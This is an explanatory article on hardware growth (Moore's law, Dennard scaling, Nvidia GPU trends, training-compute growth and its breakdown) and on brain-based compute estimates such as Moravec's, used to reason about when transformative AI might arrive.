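# Moore's Law, Hardware Growth and the Timing of Transformative AI

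## What is Moore's law, and how does it become an argument about dates?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's memory and logic, and for most of the past sixty years, more of them per chip has meant more computation for the same money. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a physical chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. It matters to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because, if growth is steady, anyone who assumes how much computation a certain kind of AI needs can work out the year in which machines will supply it.

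### What Moore observed

Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost per component until defects spoil too many chips. At any date, then, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component, and in 1965 that number was about 50. Moore noted that it had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason why the rate should change much for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975 (ten doublings of 64 give 65,536). He extrapolated from only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

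Ten years later the trend had held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, analyzed what had sustained it. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called device and circuit cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and isolation. He thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

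Moore's 1975 forecast correctly predicted that the doubling time would settle at around two years, but his reasoning was partly wrong. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, traces the forecast to one kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which Moore expected to use up the remaining room for clever design over the next few years. Those memories failed because background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown therefore came almost at once, and chips ended the decade with fewer components than Moore had predicted.

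Nothing in physics fixes that figure. Moore himself made the trend depend on economics, expecting manufacturers to keep reducing defects for as long as it was worth the effort. Mollick argues that the law looks so accurate because people kept rewriting it. In 1965 it concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. By the early 1980s engineers read it as a rule about the density of memory chips, and in a popular version, chip performance doubles every eighteen months. Companies also set production goals by the law, which helped to make it come true. Such a trend can last for decades, but extrapolating it assumes that the industry will be able to continue it and will choose to pay for it.

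Packing more transistors into the same area makes a chip hotter unless each one draws less power. A second regularity, Dennard scaling, offered a way to achieve that. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his co-workers showed the effect of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. If dimensions and voltage shrink to 0.7 of their former values, C also falls to 0.7, f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, and both power and area fall to 0.49. A chip could thus hold twice as many transistors and run them about 40% faster with no more heat per square millimetre. Chip makers followed this method only in part. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that chip makers kept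 the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and that power density rose 30-fold, mainly because designers raised clock frequencies faster than the transistors themselves sped up. Leakage later limited how far voltages could fall. A transistor leaks current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it switches on. From the 130-nanometre generation of chips onwards, supply voltages fell slowly, if at all. The insulating layer inside the transistor also leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick, according to the blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), which dates the halt to 2007, when clock frequencies stopped rising. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) says the scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. "Around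 2005" is therefore a fair date for when the trouble became plain, but a little early for the end of Dennard scaling.

### Four things that go by the name of hardware growth

Writers quote growth either as a doubling time or as a yearly factor. A quantity that doubles every T years grows each year by a factor of g = 2^(1/T), so T = ln 2 / ln g. Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, and doubling every eighteen months means a factor of 1.59. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 32 and the second to a factor of about 100.

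Moore's law predicts that the number of transistors per chip will double every two years. Hennessy and Patterson, two computer architects who won the Turing Award, say that this growth began to slow around 2000 and that by 2018 chips were roughly 15-fold below Moore's prediction. If the whole gap opened in those eighteen years, the number of transistors per chip grew about 34-fold instead of the predicted 512-fold, doubling about every three and a half years.

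Speed per chip is the number of operations a chip performs per second. For AI the usual unit is FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Speed used to rise with the transistor count because Dennard scaling let the clock run faster. In the abstract of the lecture behind their article, Hennessy and Patterson (2018) report that performance grew 60% a year during the 1980s, but only 3% in the latest year for a single core, the part of a processor that works through one stream of instructions. Speed doubles in about eighteen months at 60% a year, but takes 23 years to double at 3%. Chipmakers responded by putting many cores side by side, though how much that helps depends on the work. If even a small part of a program must run in sequence, 64 cores make it far less than 64 times faster. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that can run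 at the same time, so AI chips kept gaining speed after single cores had stalled.

Speed per dollar, or price-performance, is another distinct measure, as Moore's 1965 forecast shows. He expected the number of components per chip to double every year, but the cost of each component to fall by 90% over five years, so components per dollar would grow by a factor of only 1.58 a year.

Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to train one model. It equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed in actual use, times the length of the training run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, kept 40% busy for 100 days, perform about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can raise this total without better chips, by buying more of them or running them longer. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading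 language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, which is far faster than the growth rate in any version of Moore's law.

### The hardware argument

*Hardware argument for AI timelines*, an entry in Issawiki, a wiki of research notes, uses the term "hardware argument" for a pattern of reasoning common in AI forecasts.

1. AI of a given kind needs an amount of compute R.
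2. Developers have an amount C₀ today, and the amount grows by a factor g every year, so that after t years they have C₀ × gᵗ.
3. In the strong form, reaching R is enough, and the AI arrives when the compute does. In the weak form, reaching R is only required, and the AI cannot arrive earlier.

Setting C₀ × gᵗ equal to R and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

years = ln(R/C₀) / ln(g)

The result is a forecast under the strong form but only an earliest date under the weak form, since the AI may follow decades later or never.

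Forecasters have based R on the computation it took to evolve humans, the computation it takes to raise a child to adulthood, or the computation an adult brain performs. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Issawiki quotes, describes the intuition that makes such figures attractive. If computing power is the main driver of progress, then systems trained with not much more computation than a brain uses might do what people do. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. The wiki entry proposes a way to check it without a human-level machine. Suppose computing on the scale of a dog's brain had become available in 1990 and thirty years later nobody had built anything with a dog's general intelligence. That would count against the strong form of the view that computing power drives progress. The check requires people to agree on when a machine has reached an animal's level, which they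 have not managed even for insects. Garfinkel notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed insect-level AI in the 1970s, that the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote around 1990 as if it had only just arrived, and that others later made the same claim for much newer systems.

This objection does not apply to the weak form, but another does. The weak form requires R to be the least compute with which anyone could build the AI, and a brain shows at most how much was enough for one design. Better algorithms also lower R. If they cut it by a factor a every year, the denominator of the formula becomes ln(g) + ln(a), and the earliest date moves closer without any new hardware.

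### A worked example

If the AI in question takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train and C₀ is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the gap is a factor of 200, and ln 200 is 5.30. This C₀ is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest model in Epoch AI's records in September 2025. The table gives the waiting time in years at three growth rates, for this requirement and for requirements ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | R = 10²⁸ | R = 10²⁹ | R = 10³⁰ |
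|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times | 24 months | 8.6 | 15.3 | 21.9 |
| 1.49 times | 21 months | 7.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 |
| 5 times | 5 months | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The date for 10²⁹ FLOP moves from about the start of 2041 to about the start of 2029, though nothing about the AI has changed. The top row applies the growth rate of transistors per chip to training compute. This is valid only if speed per chip grows as fast as the transistor count and developers keep using the same number of chips for the same length of time, which they have not done in recent years.

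The growth rate also determines how far an error in R shifts the date. A tenfold error shifts it by ln 10 / ln g, which is 5.8 years if compute grows 1.49 times a year but only 1.4 years at 5 times. Someone who expects fast growth therefore needs a less precise estimate of R, provided the growth lasts. If compute grew fivefold a year for two years and then slowed to 1.49 times a year, reaching 10²⁹ FLOP would take 7.2 years instead of 3.3.

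C₀ is uncertain too. Epoch AI bases its figure for Grok 4 largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, but marks the estimate as speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5×10²⁵ and 2×10²⁶. A fourfold range like that shifts the projected date by three and a half years at the slower growth rate and by less than one year at the faster rate.

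A nearer threshold makes the formula easier to check against events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened on 17 September 2025, asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. Reaching that threshold from 5×10²⁶ FLOP takes one doubling. At a growth rate of five times a year, the doubling is complete in February 2026. At 1.49 times a year, it is complete in mid-June 2027, about two weeks after the deadline.

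### What would count as transformative

The argument only works for a kind of AI that an observer could recognise when it arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. The evidence for a change in the economy would differ from the evidence for a change in research.

AI would be commercially transformative if customers paid enough to cover its full cost, including capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply), and output per hour of work then rose well above its earlier trend. That rise would have to span many industries and last for years. Large revenues would not be enough evidence, because firms may have moved money to AI from other software or staff without the economy producing any more.

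AI would be scientifically transformative if, for a given amount of research time and money, the rate of results that other people confirm and use rose well above its trend. Such results include theorems that survive checking, medicines that pass trials and materials that reach production. Counts of papers are a poor substitute for this measure because AI makes papers easier to write. Test scores are a poor substitute too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates existing benchmarks and forecasts that by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from plain-language instructions, help mathematicians formalise proof sketches and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. All of that could happen without changing the rate of new medicines, if laboratories and clinical trials are what limit it.

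The two kinds of AI may thus have different values of R, and the cost of inference (running a model after training) affects them differently. A research institute might pay a very large bill for one important proof. A company that wants to automate its invoices will compare the price of each answer with a clerk's wage, so its decision depends on price-performance as well as on whether a capable enough model exists.

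## How fast is AI computing power growing, and how much of that is better chips?

Training compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, much faster than chips have improved. On a log scale, better chips account for roughly a quarter of this growth. Spending accounts for most of the rest, because developers use more chips each year and train each model for longer. These figures exclude gains from algorithmic progress.

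### Ordinary processors and AI chips

Transistor counts on central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers) have fallen behind Moore's law. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plots these counts from 1975 to 2025 beside a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The data come from a processor database that Koomey's firm has been building with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a release planned for November 2026. He gives no new growth rate to compare with Hennessy and Patterson's estimate of the shortfall. His value for each year is a geometric mean that weights small and large processors equally, so a change in the mix of products could also affect it.

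AI developers rely mainly on another kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which, like training a neural network, takes many simple calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 by Nvidia, which has more than 90% of that market. The paper fits a constant yearly growth rate to each measure, and the last column of the table compounds that rate over the 18 years.

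| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.43 years | about 6,100-fold |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.67 years | about 1,700-fold |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | about 44-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | about 39-fold |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 years | about 12-fold |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | about 2-fold |

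Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between memory and the computing circuits. The number of bits used to store each number determines the precision of the arithmetic. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit number but holds fewer digits.

Both speeds grew faster than the 41% a year that a two-year doubling implies, while memory grew at about half that rate. Speed with 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need, grew by 20% to 40% a year, depending on how many 64-bit circuits Nvidia put on the chip. The fastest GPU of each year improved slightly faster than the range as a whole, at 69% a year for 16-bit numbers, but its price rose 23% a year and its rated power 8.6%.

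### How AI chips outran their transistors

Moore attributed the growth of his day to larger chips, finer lines and clever design. Nvidia has relied heavily on size and design. Its most important design change came in 2017 with the Tensor Core, a circuit that only multiplies and adds small grids of numbers. An ordinary core on an Nvidia GPU performs one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. The first Tensor Core could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Neural networks spend most of their time on this operation, so they get almost the full speedup, while programs that do other kinds of arithmetic gain little.

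Lower precision helped too. A 16-bit calculation takes up less of the chip than a 32-bit one and needs half the memory, and neural networks tolerate the rounding errors. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016, and together with the Tensor Cores they raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Later chips also handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and each halving of the number of bits usually doubles the speed. To make room for these circuits, Nvidia cut the number of 64-bit units on the B300, its top GPU of 2025, so sharply that Del Sozzo and colleagues left the chip out of their main 64-bit trend.

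Nvidia also made its GPUs bigger. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's chips were already close to that limit. With the Blackwell generation in 2024, the company began joining several pieces of silicon with fast links and selling them as one GPU. The study counts each package as one chip, so part of the growth in speed per chip comes from using more silicon. Power draw also rose, from 171 watts for the C870 in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300. A B300 draws two to three times as much power as the fastest server processors from Intel and AMD, and costs almost five times as much.

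Some of these gains can happen only once, such as the gain from adding matrix circuits. In 2017, Nvidia had already added them but its main rival, AMD, had not, and Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's with 16-bit numbers. AMD added them in 2020, which let it catch up, and by 2025 its best GPU was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because lower precision and multi-piece packages may soon bring diminishing returns.

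Epoch AI's earlier studies put the growth of 16-bit speed at 36% a year, compared with Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62%. Epoch AI covered 170 devices from many makers and fitted one trend to ordinary cores and another to Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that many of those devices are seldom used, and that the two kinds of core belong in one trend because they compete for space on the chip. The single trend is the better measure of what buyers of Nvidia's GPUs received. A forecaster has more reason to prefer separate trends, because a line fitted across the arrival of the Tensor Core treats a single jump as steady growth.

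### Why Huang's law overstates progress

People also cite a much faster rate, known as Huang's law after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In Nvidia's 2024 version, AI chips had become about a thousand times faster in eight years. Nvidia compared the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

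The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits normally doubles a chip's speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 normally makes it four times as fast. The B200's figure also assumes sparsity, a method of skipping zeros that doubles the rated speed if at least two of every four numbers in the data are zero. Dividing the gain by eight to remove both effects leaves about 130-fold, or 84% a year. The starting date also inflates the growth rate, because the P100 was the last generation before the Tensor Core.

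Del Sozzo and colleagues reject Huang's law as a measure of progress because it is based on five chips and because it mixes numerical precisions, counting gains from lower precision that cannot continue. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would reduce it to a single bit. If each halving doubles performance, as is usual, lower precision can add at most another factor of four.

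A similar objection applies to their own 16-bit trend. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the trend uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips, and switching formats raises the growth rate. The authors reply that those chips did process 16-bit numbers at that speed, and that they do not assume precision will fall further. Their reply holds for the past, but it also suggests that the 51% growth rate for 32-bit numbers is a more cautious starting point for a projection, although that trend also jumped in 2020, when Nvidia extended the Tensor Core to 32-bit work.

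### What a dollar of chips buys

A developer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, so speed per dollar matters more to a forecast than speed per chip. Epoch AI estimates it from the sales of 24 kinds of AI chip between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, the calculation divides all the computing speed sold by all the money spent:

speed per dollar = Σ(speed × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

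The sums cover the chips sold in that quarter, so a chip that few people buy hardly affects the result. Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip therefore gets the same score for 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second as for 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Unlike Huang's law, this measure does not count lower precision alone as progress.

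By this measure, speed per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then speed per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips accounted for about $8 billion of the $39 billion spent in the last quarter of 2024, and $48 billion of the $60 billion spent in the same quarter a year later. They offered roughly twice the performance per dollar of the H100, the chip that had dominated sales before.

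A constant growth rate only roughly describes such a staircase, and it depends on where the series begins and ends. Between the first quarter and the last, speed per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the line passes between a flat stretch and a steep one. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the average rose by only 2% to 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when most buyers had already switched. A longer comparison gives some support to the 49%. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance by Epoch AI's measure. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, a gain of about 49% a year over nine years, but this compares only two chips.

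Other estimates are lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, without adjusting prices for inflation. They found no reliable price for about a third of the chips, since Nvidia seldom publishes prices and large buyers negotiate their own. They also cite Epoch AI's earlier figure of 30%, and work by the economist Martin Baily and his co-authors, who estimated that the price of computing speed fell about 24% a year.

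| Estimate | Chips covered | Growth in speed per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier studies | 170 devices of many makers, 16-bit | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Baily and co-authors | GPUs of all classes, 32-bit, without Tensor Cores | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, sales-based | AI chips bought in 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

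The estimates differ mainly in what they count. Baily and his co-authors include chips for laptops and games, which nobody uses to train large models. The sales-based estimate is closest to what AI companies bought, but it covers only three years, and most of the growth it shows comes from one change of chip generation.

The sales-based figure also has weaknesses. Epoch AI assumes that each chip's price stays constant, except for the H100's, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It values the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. The figure also leaves out servers, networks and buildings, which Epoch AI notes add substantial costs. Those costs need not fall as chips improve.

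The score still depends a little on precision. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Nvidia's B300 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its score is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. The American export rules that define this measure use the highest score, and the 200-fold gain of the closely related GB300 over the P100 suggests that Epoch AI does too. If so, a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers would get about a third less from the chip than its score implies.

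### Peak speed and useful work

All these figures are based on peak speed, which a chip reaches only under ideal conditions. Nvidia calculates it from a clock frequency that the chip can hold for a limited time before it overheats. Memory is a more serious limit. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads 4×10¹² bytes per second from its memory. To run at its peak, it must perform 250 operations on every byte it reads. When a language model generates text for one user, the chip reads each of the model's stored 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at 0.4% of its peak, and doubling the peak would not generate the text any faster.

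Operators get round this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each number once and uses it for all of them. Training benefits in the same way from processing large batches of text together. But chips have become harder to use at full speed. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew 32% a year, or about 150-fold since 2007.

Agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps and calls other programs along the way, depends more on memory. Each step has to take account of everything that came before, so the system stores intermediate results for each conversation instead of recalculating them all. Users can share the model but not most of these stored results. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, describes how long conversations fill the fast memory on the GPU, so that operators have to move stored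 results to slower memory and between machines. Speed then depends on the size of the memory and the links between chips, as well as on how fast the chips do arithmetic.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, listed in its *AI chips* among the reports for November 2026, adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* applies the index to chip sales and reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A given amount of peak speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

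Over the long run, peak speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, so it overstates the gain for work that depends on memory. In the latest year it understated the gain for agents, but one year doesn't establish a trend, and a system that has removed one bottleneck may soon be limited by another. Peak speed remains the more useful guide for training, where chips spend more of their time on arithmetic.

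### Training compute and chip sales

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) drew wide attention to the growth of training compute. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's later records include models that fit roughly the same pace. AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, took 4.7×10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and Google's translation system GNMT took 6.6×10²¹ FLOP four years later, an increase of about 11-fold a year.

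This pace did not last. If compute had kept growing 11.5-fold a year after GNMT, the largest training run in July 2025 would have taken about 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4, released that month, took about 5×10²⁶, less than a 20,000th as much. The early growth started from very small budgets, which a laboratory can multiply without spending much. A forecaster who extrapolated it in 2018 would have expected some thresholds to be reached years too early.

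A slower growth estimate based on a longer record has held up better. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models published since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2, though its headline figure is 4.4. The models scatter widely around the trend line because they include small academic projects as well as each year's largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth for leading language models at five times a year.

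Comparing individual models gives somewhat lower rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.1×10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 2.1×10²⁵ to train GPT-4 in 2023, a 4.5-fold increase per year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the increase was 3.9-fold per year. Single pairs of models are poor evidence for a trend, but they are a reason to take the lower half of Epoch AI's interval for the fivefold rate as seriously as the upper half.

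The supply of chips has grown more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush to buy H100s, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of the quarter that ended in July 2026.

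Quarterly sales add to the world's stock of AI compute, which has been growing even faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. If few old chips went out of service, about two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Because so much of it is new, its growth rate responds quickly to changes in spending. If companies had bought no more chips in 2026 than in 2025, the stock would have grown by about two thirds instead of tripling again.

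Training compute can outpace chip sales partly because developers have been running their chips for longer on each model.

### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018 by fitting separate trends to the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
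|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | 3.74–4.62 |

Multiplying the three factors gives 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.65, well short of 4.17. Rounding explains little of the difference, since the rounded values 1.4, 1.7 and 1.5 give 3.57. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Developers publish different details about different models, and each trend uses only the models for which the relevant detail is known. For example, if companies stopped disclosing how many chips they used just as their clusters became very large, the trend in the number of chips would rest on older, smaller clusters and come out too low, while the trend in total compute could still include the new models.

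Epoch AI checked this using only the models for which all three details are known. It multiplied the three together for each model and fitted a trend to the results, which grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. That does not differ significantly from the direct measurement. The calculation should also include the share of peak speed that developers achieve, but only 22 models had an estimate of it, and Epoch AI left it out of the main analysis. That share seems to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

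Growth factors multiply, so their shares of the total are not obvious from the factors themselves. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 = 0.34 + 0.52 + 0.43 = 1.29

Faster chips account for 0.34 of the 1.29, or 27%, while additional chips account for 41% and longer training runs for 33%. These shares depend somewhat on which models are included. Counting the five largest models at each date instead of the ten largest raises the share from additional chips to 48%. If the data begin in 2017, the year of the first Tensor Core, chip speed grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year and its share rises to about a third.

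More chips cost money, and so do longer training runs, because a company has to rent the chips for longer or give up another use of them. Run length cannot keep growing by a factor of 1.53 a year for long. At that rate, a 100-day run would grow to more than two years after five years, and its hardware would be out of date before it finished.

Part of the 27% also reflects higher spending, because faster chips cost more. If the price of each chip rose 15% a year, as it did across Nvidia's data-centre range, speed per dollar would have grown only about 1.23 times a year, and better speed per dollar would account for only about a sixth of the growth. This estimate mixes two sets of chips and ignores inflation, so it is only a rough lower figure.

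Costs offer a more direct check. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. If compute grows 5 times a year, each dollar buys 1.43 times as much training compute as it did the year before. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute (ln 3.5 / ln 5) and cheaper compute for the other 22%. The split is similar for the supercomputers companies use to train their models. In an Epoch AI study of more than 500 of them, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost doubled every year.

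| What grew | Total growth per year | Growth in spending per year | Share from spending | Share from cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 3.5 times | 78% | 22% |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 2 times | 76% | 24% |
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2023 to 2025 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times | 65% | 35% |

The last row is calculated from the quarterly sales and prices in Epoch AI's study of speed per dollar. Its total is higher than the 2.5 times a year for quarterly sales partly because it includes the end of the 2023 rush. All three rows come from Epoch AI and share some of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

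The average in that last row covers very different years. In 2024, buyers spent 3.1 times as much on AI chips as in 2023, and each dollar bought 23% more performance, so better value supplied only about 15% of the growth. In 2025, spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%, so better value supplied 57%. Its share rose because Blackwell chips reached most buyers within about a year, after a long period in which speed per dollar had barely improved.

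Over several years, higher spending has still accounted for most of the growth in AI computing power, and companies can reverse their spending decisions. If a developer's training budget stopped growing, its compute would grow perhaps 1.4 to 1.5 times a year from better chips, instead of 5 times.

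## Can the computing power of the brain tell us when AI arrives?

The hardware argument requires a figure for R, the compute that a given kind of AI needs, and the oldest way to get that figure is from the human brain. Forecasters estimate how many operations per second would match the brain's work, then predict when a machine that fast will be cheap. Hans Moravec, who made the best-known estimate, was roughly right about when the hardware would arrive. But his figure is for running a mind, and training the AI of the 2020s took vastly more computation.

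### Moravec's case for raw power

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford's AI laboratory, writing programs that judged distance by comparing two images. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to run even these programs in real time, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas.

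Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated the gap in computing power between computers and the brain. He treated the human visual system as about 1,000 layers, each of which applies one simple operation to a million-point image ten times a second. That makes 10,000 operations per second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a program can skip parts of a picture. For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off every millisecond, and estimated a gap of about a million times.

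He compared AI to early aviation. An aircraft with a weak engine has to be almost perfect to leave the ground, but a strong engine lets engineers fly a bad design and improve it. Faster computers would likewise let AI researchers test schemes that they could previously only argue about. He also thought intelligence might be easier to build than his colleagues assumed, because evolution had produced clever animals on separate branches of the tree of life, including octopuses, crows and apes.

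Moravec also gave a date, predicting that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, each somewhat weaker than the PDP-10. He put the current price of such a computer at $1,000 and expected prices to fall 1,000-fold in ten years. According to prices he later published, a million dollars bought about a hundred of them in the mid-1980s. His forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 10,000, partly because his starting price was too low. He later dated the first $1,000 machine with roughly the PDP-10's speed to 1990.

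### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, is dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the essay. He doubted that compute was sufficient, because he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also denied that more compute was necessary, because he thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He thus rejected both the strong and the weak form of the hardware argument. He did grant that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase, which is consistent with his other views because faster machines can save time even if they aren't strictly needed.

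McCarthy's sharpest objection was to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and merely too slow to run. He called this false and used Moravec's own numbers to argue that, if speed were all that was missing, Moravec could already demonstrate human-level vision, though slowly. At 160 seconds per operation, all 1,000 layers would take 160,000 seconds for one picture, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine, the KL-10, would need about nine hours.

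This argument is hard to answer if the program already exists, since a slow computer with enough memory can run anything a fast one can. It has less force if researchers still have to find the program by trial and error, as the comparison with aviation implies. At two days per picture, they can't try many ideas. Compute then matters mainly for the search, and Moravec's figure for the brain doesn't measure how much the search needs.

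### Did AI stagnate for lack of computing power?

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) gave a fuller answer in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that nobody had yet tested his view fairly. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second, because researchers had used the progress to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The price of 1 MIPS fell from a few million dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 by the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS in 1998. Programs began to read print and recognise speech, and robots drove across country.

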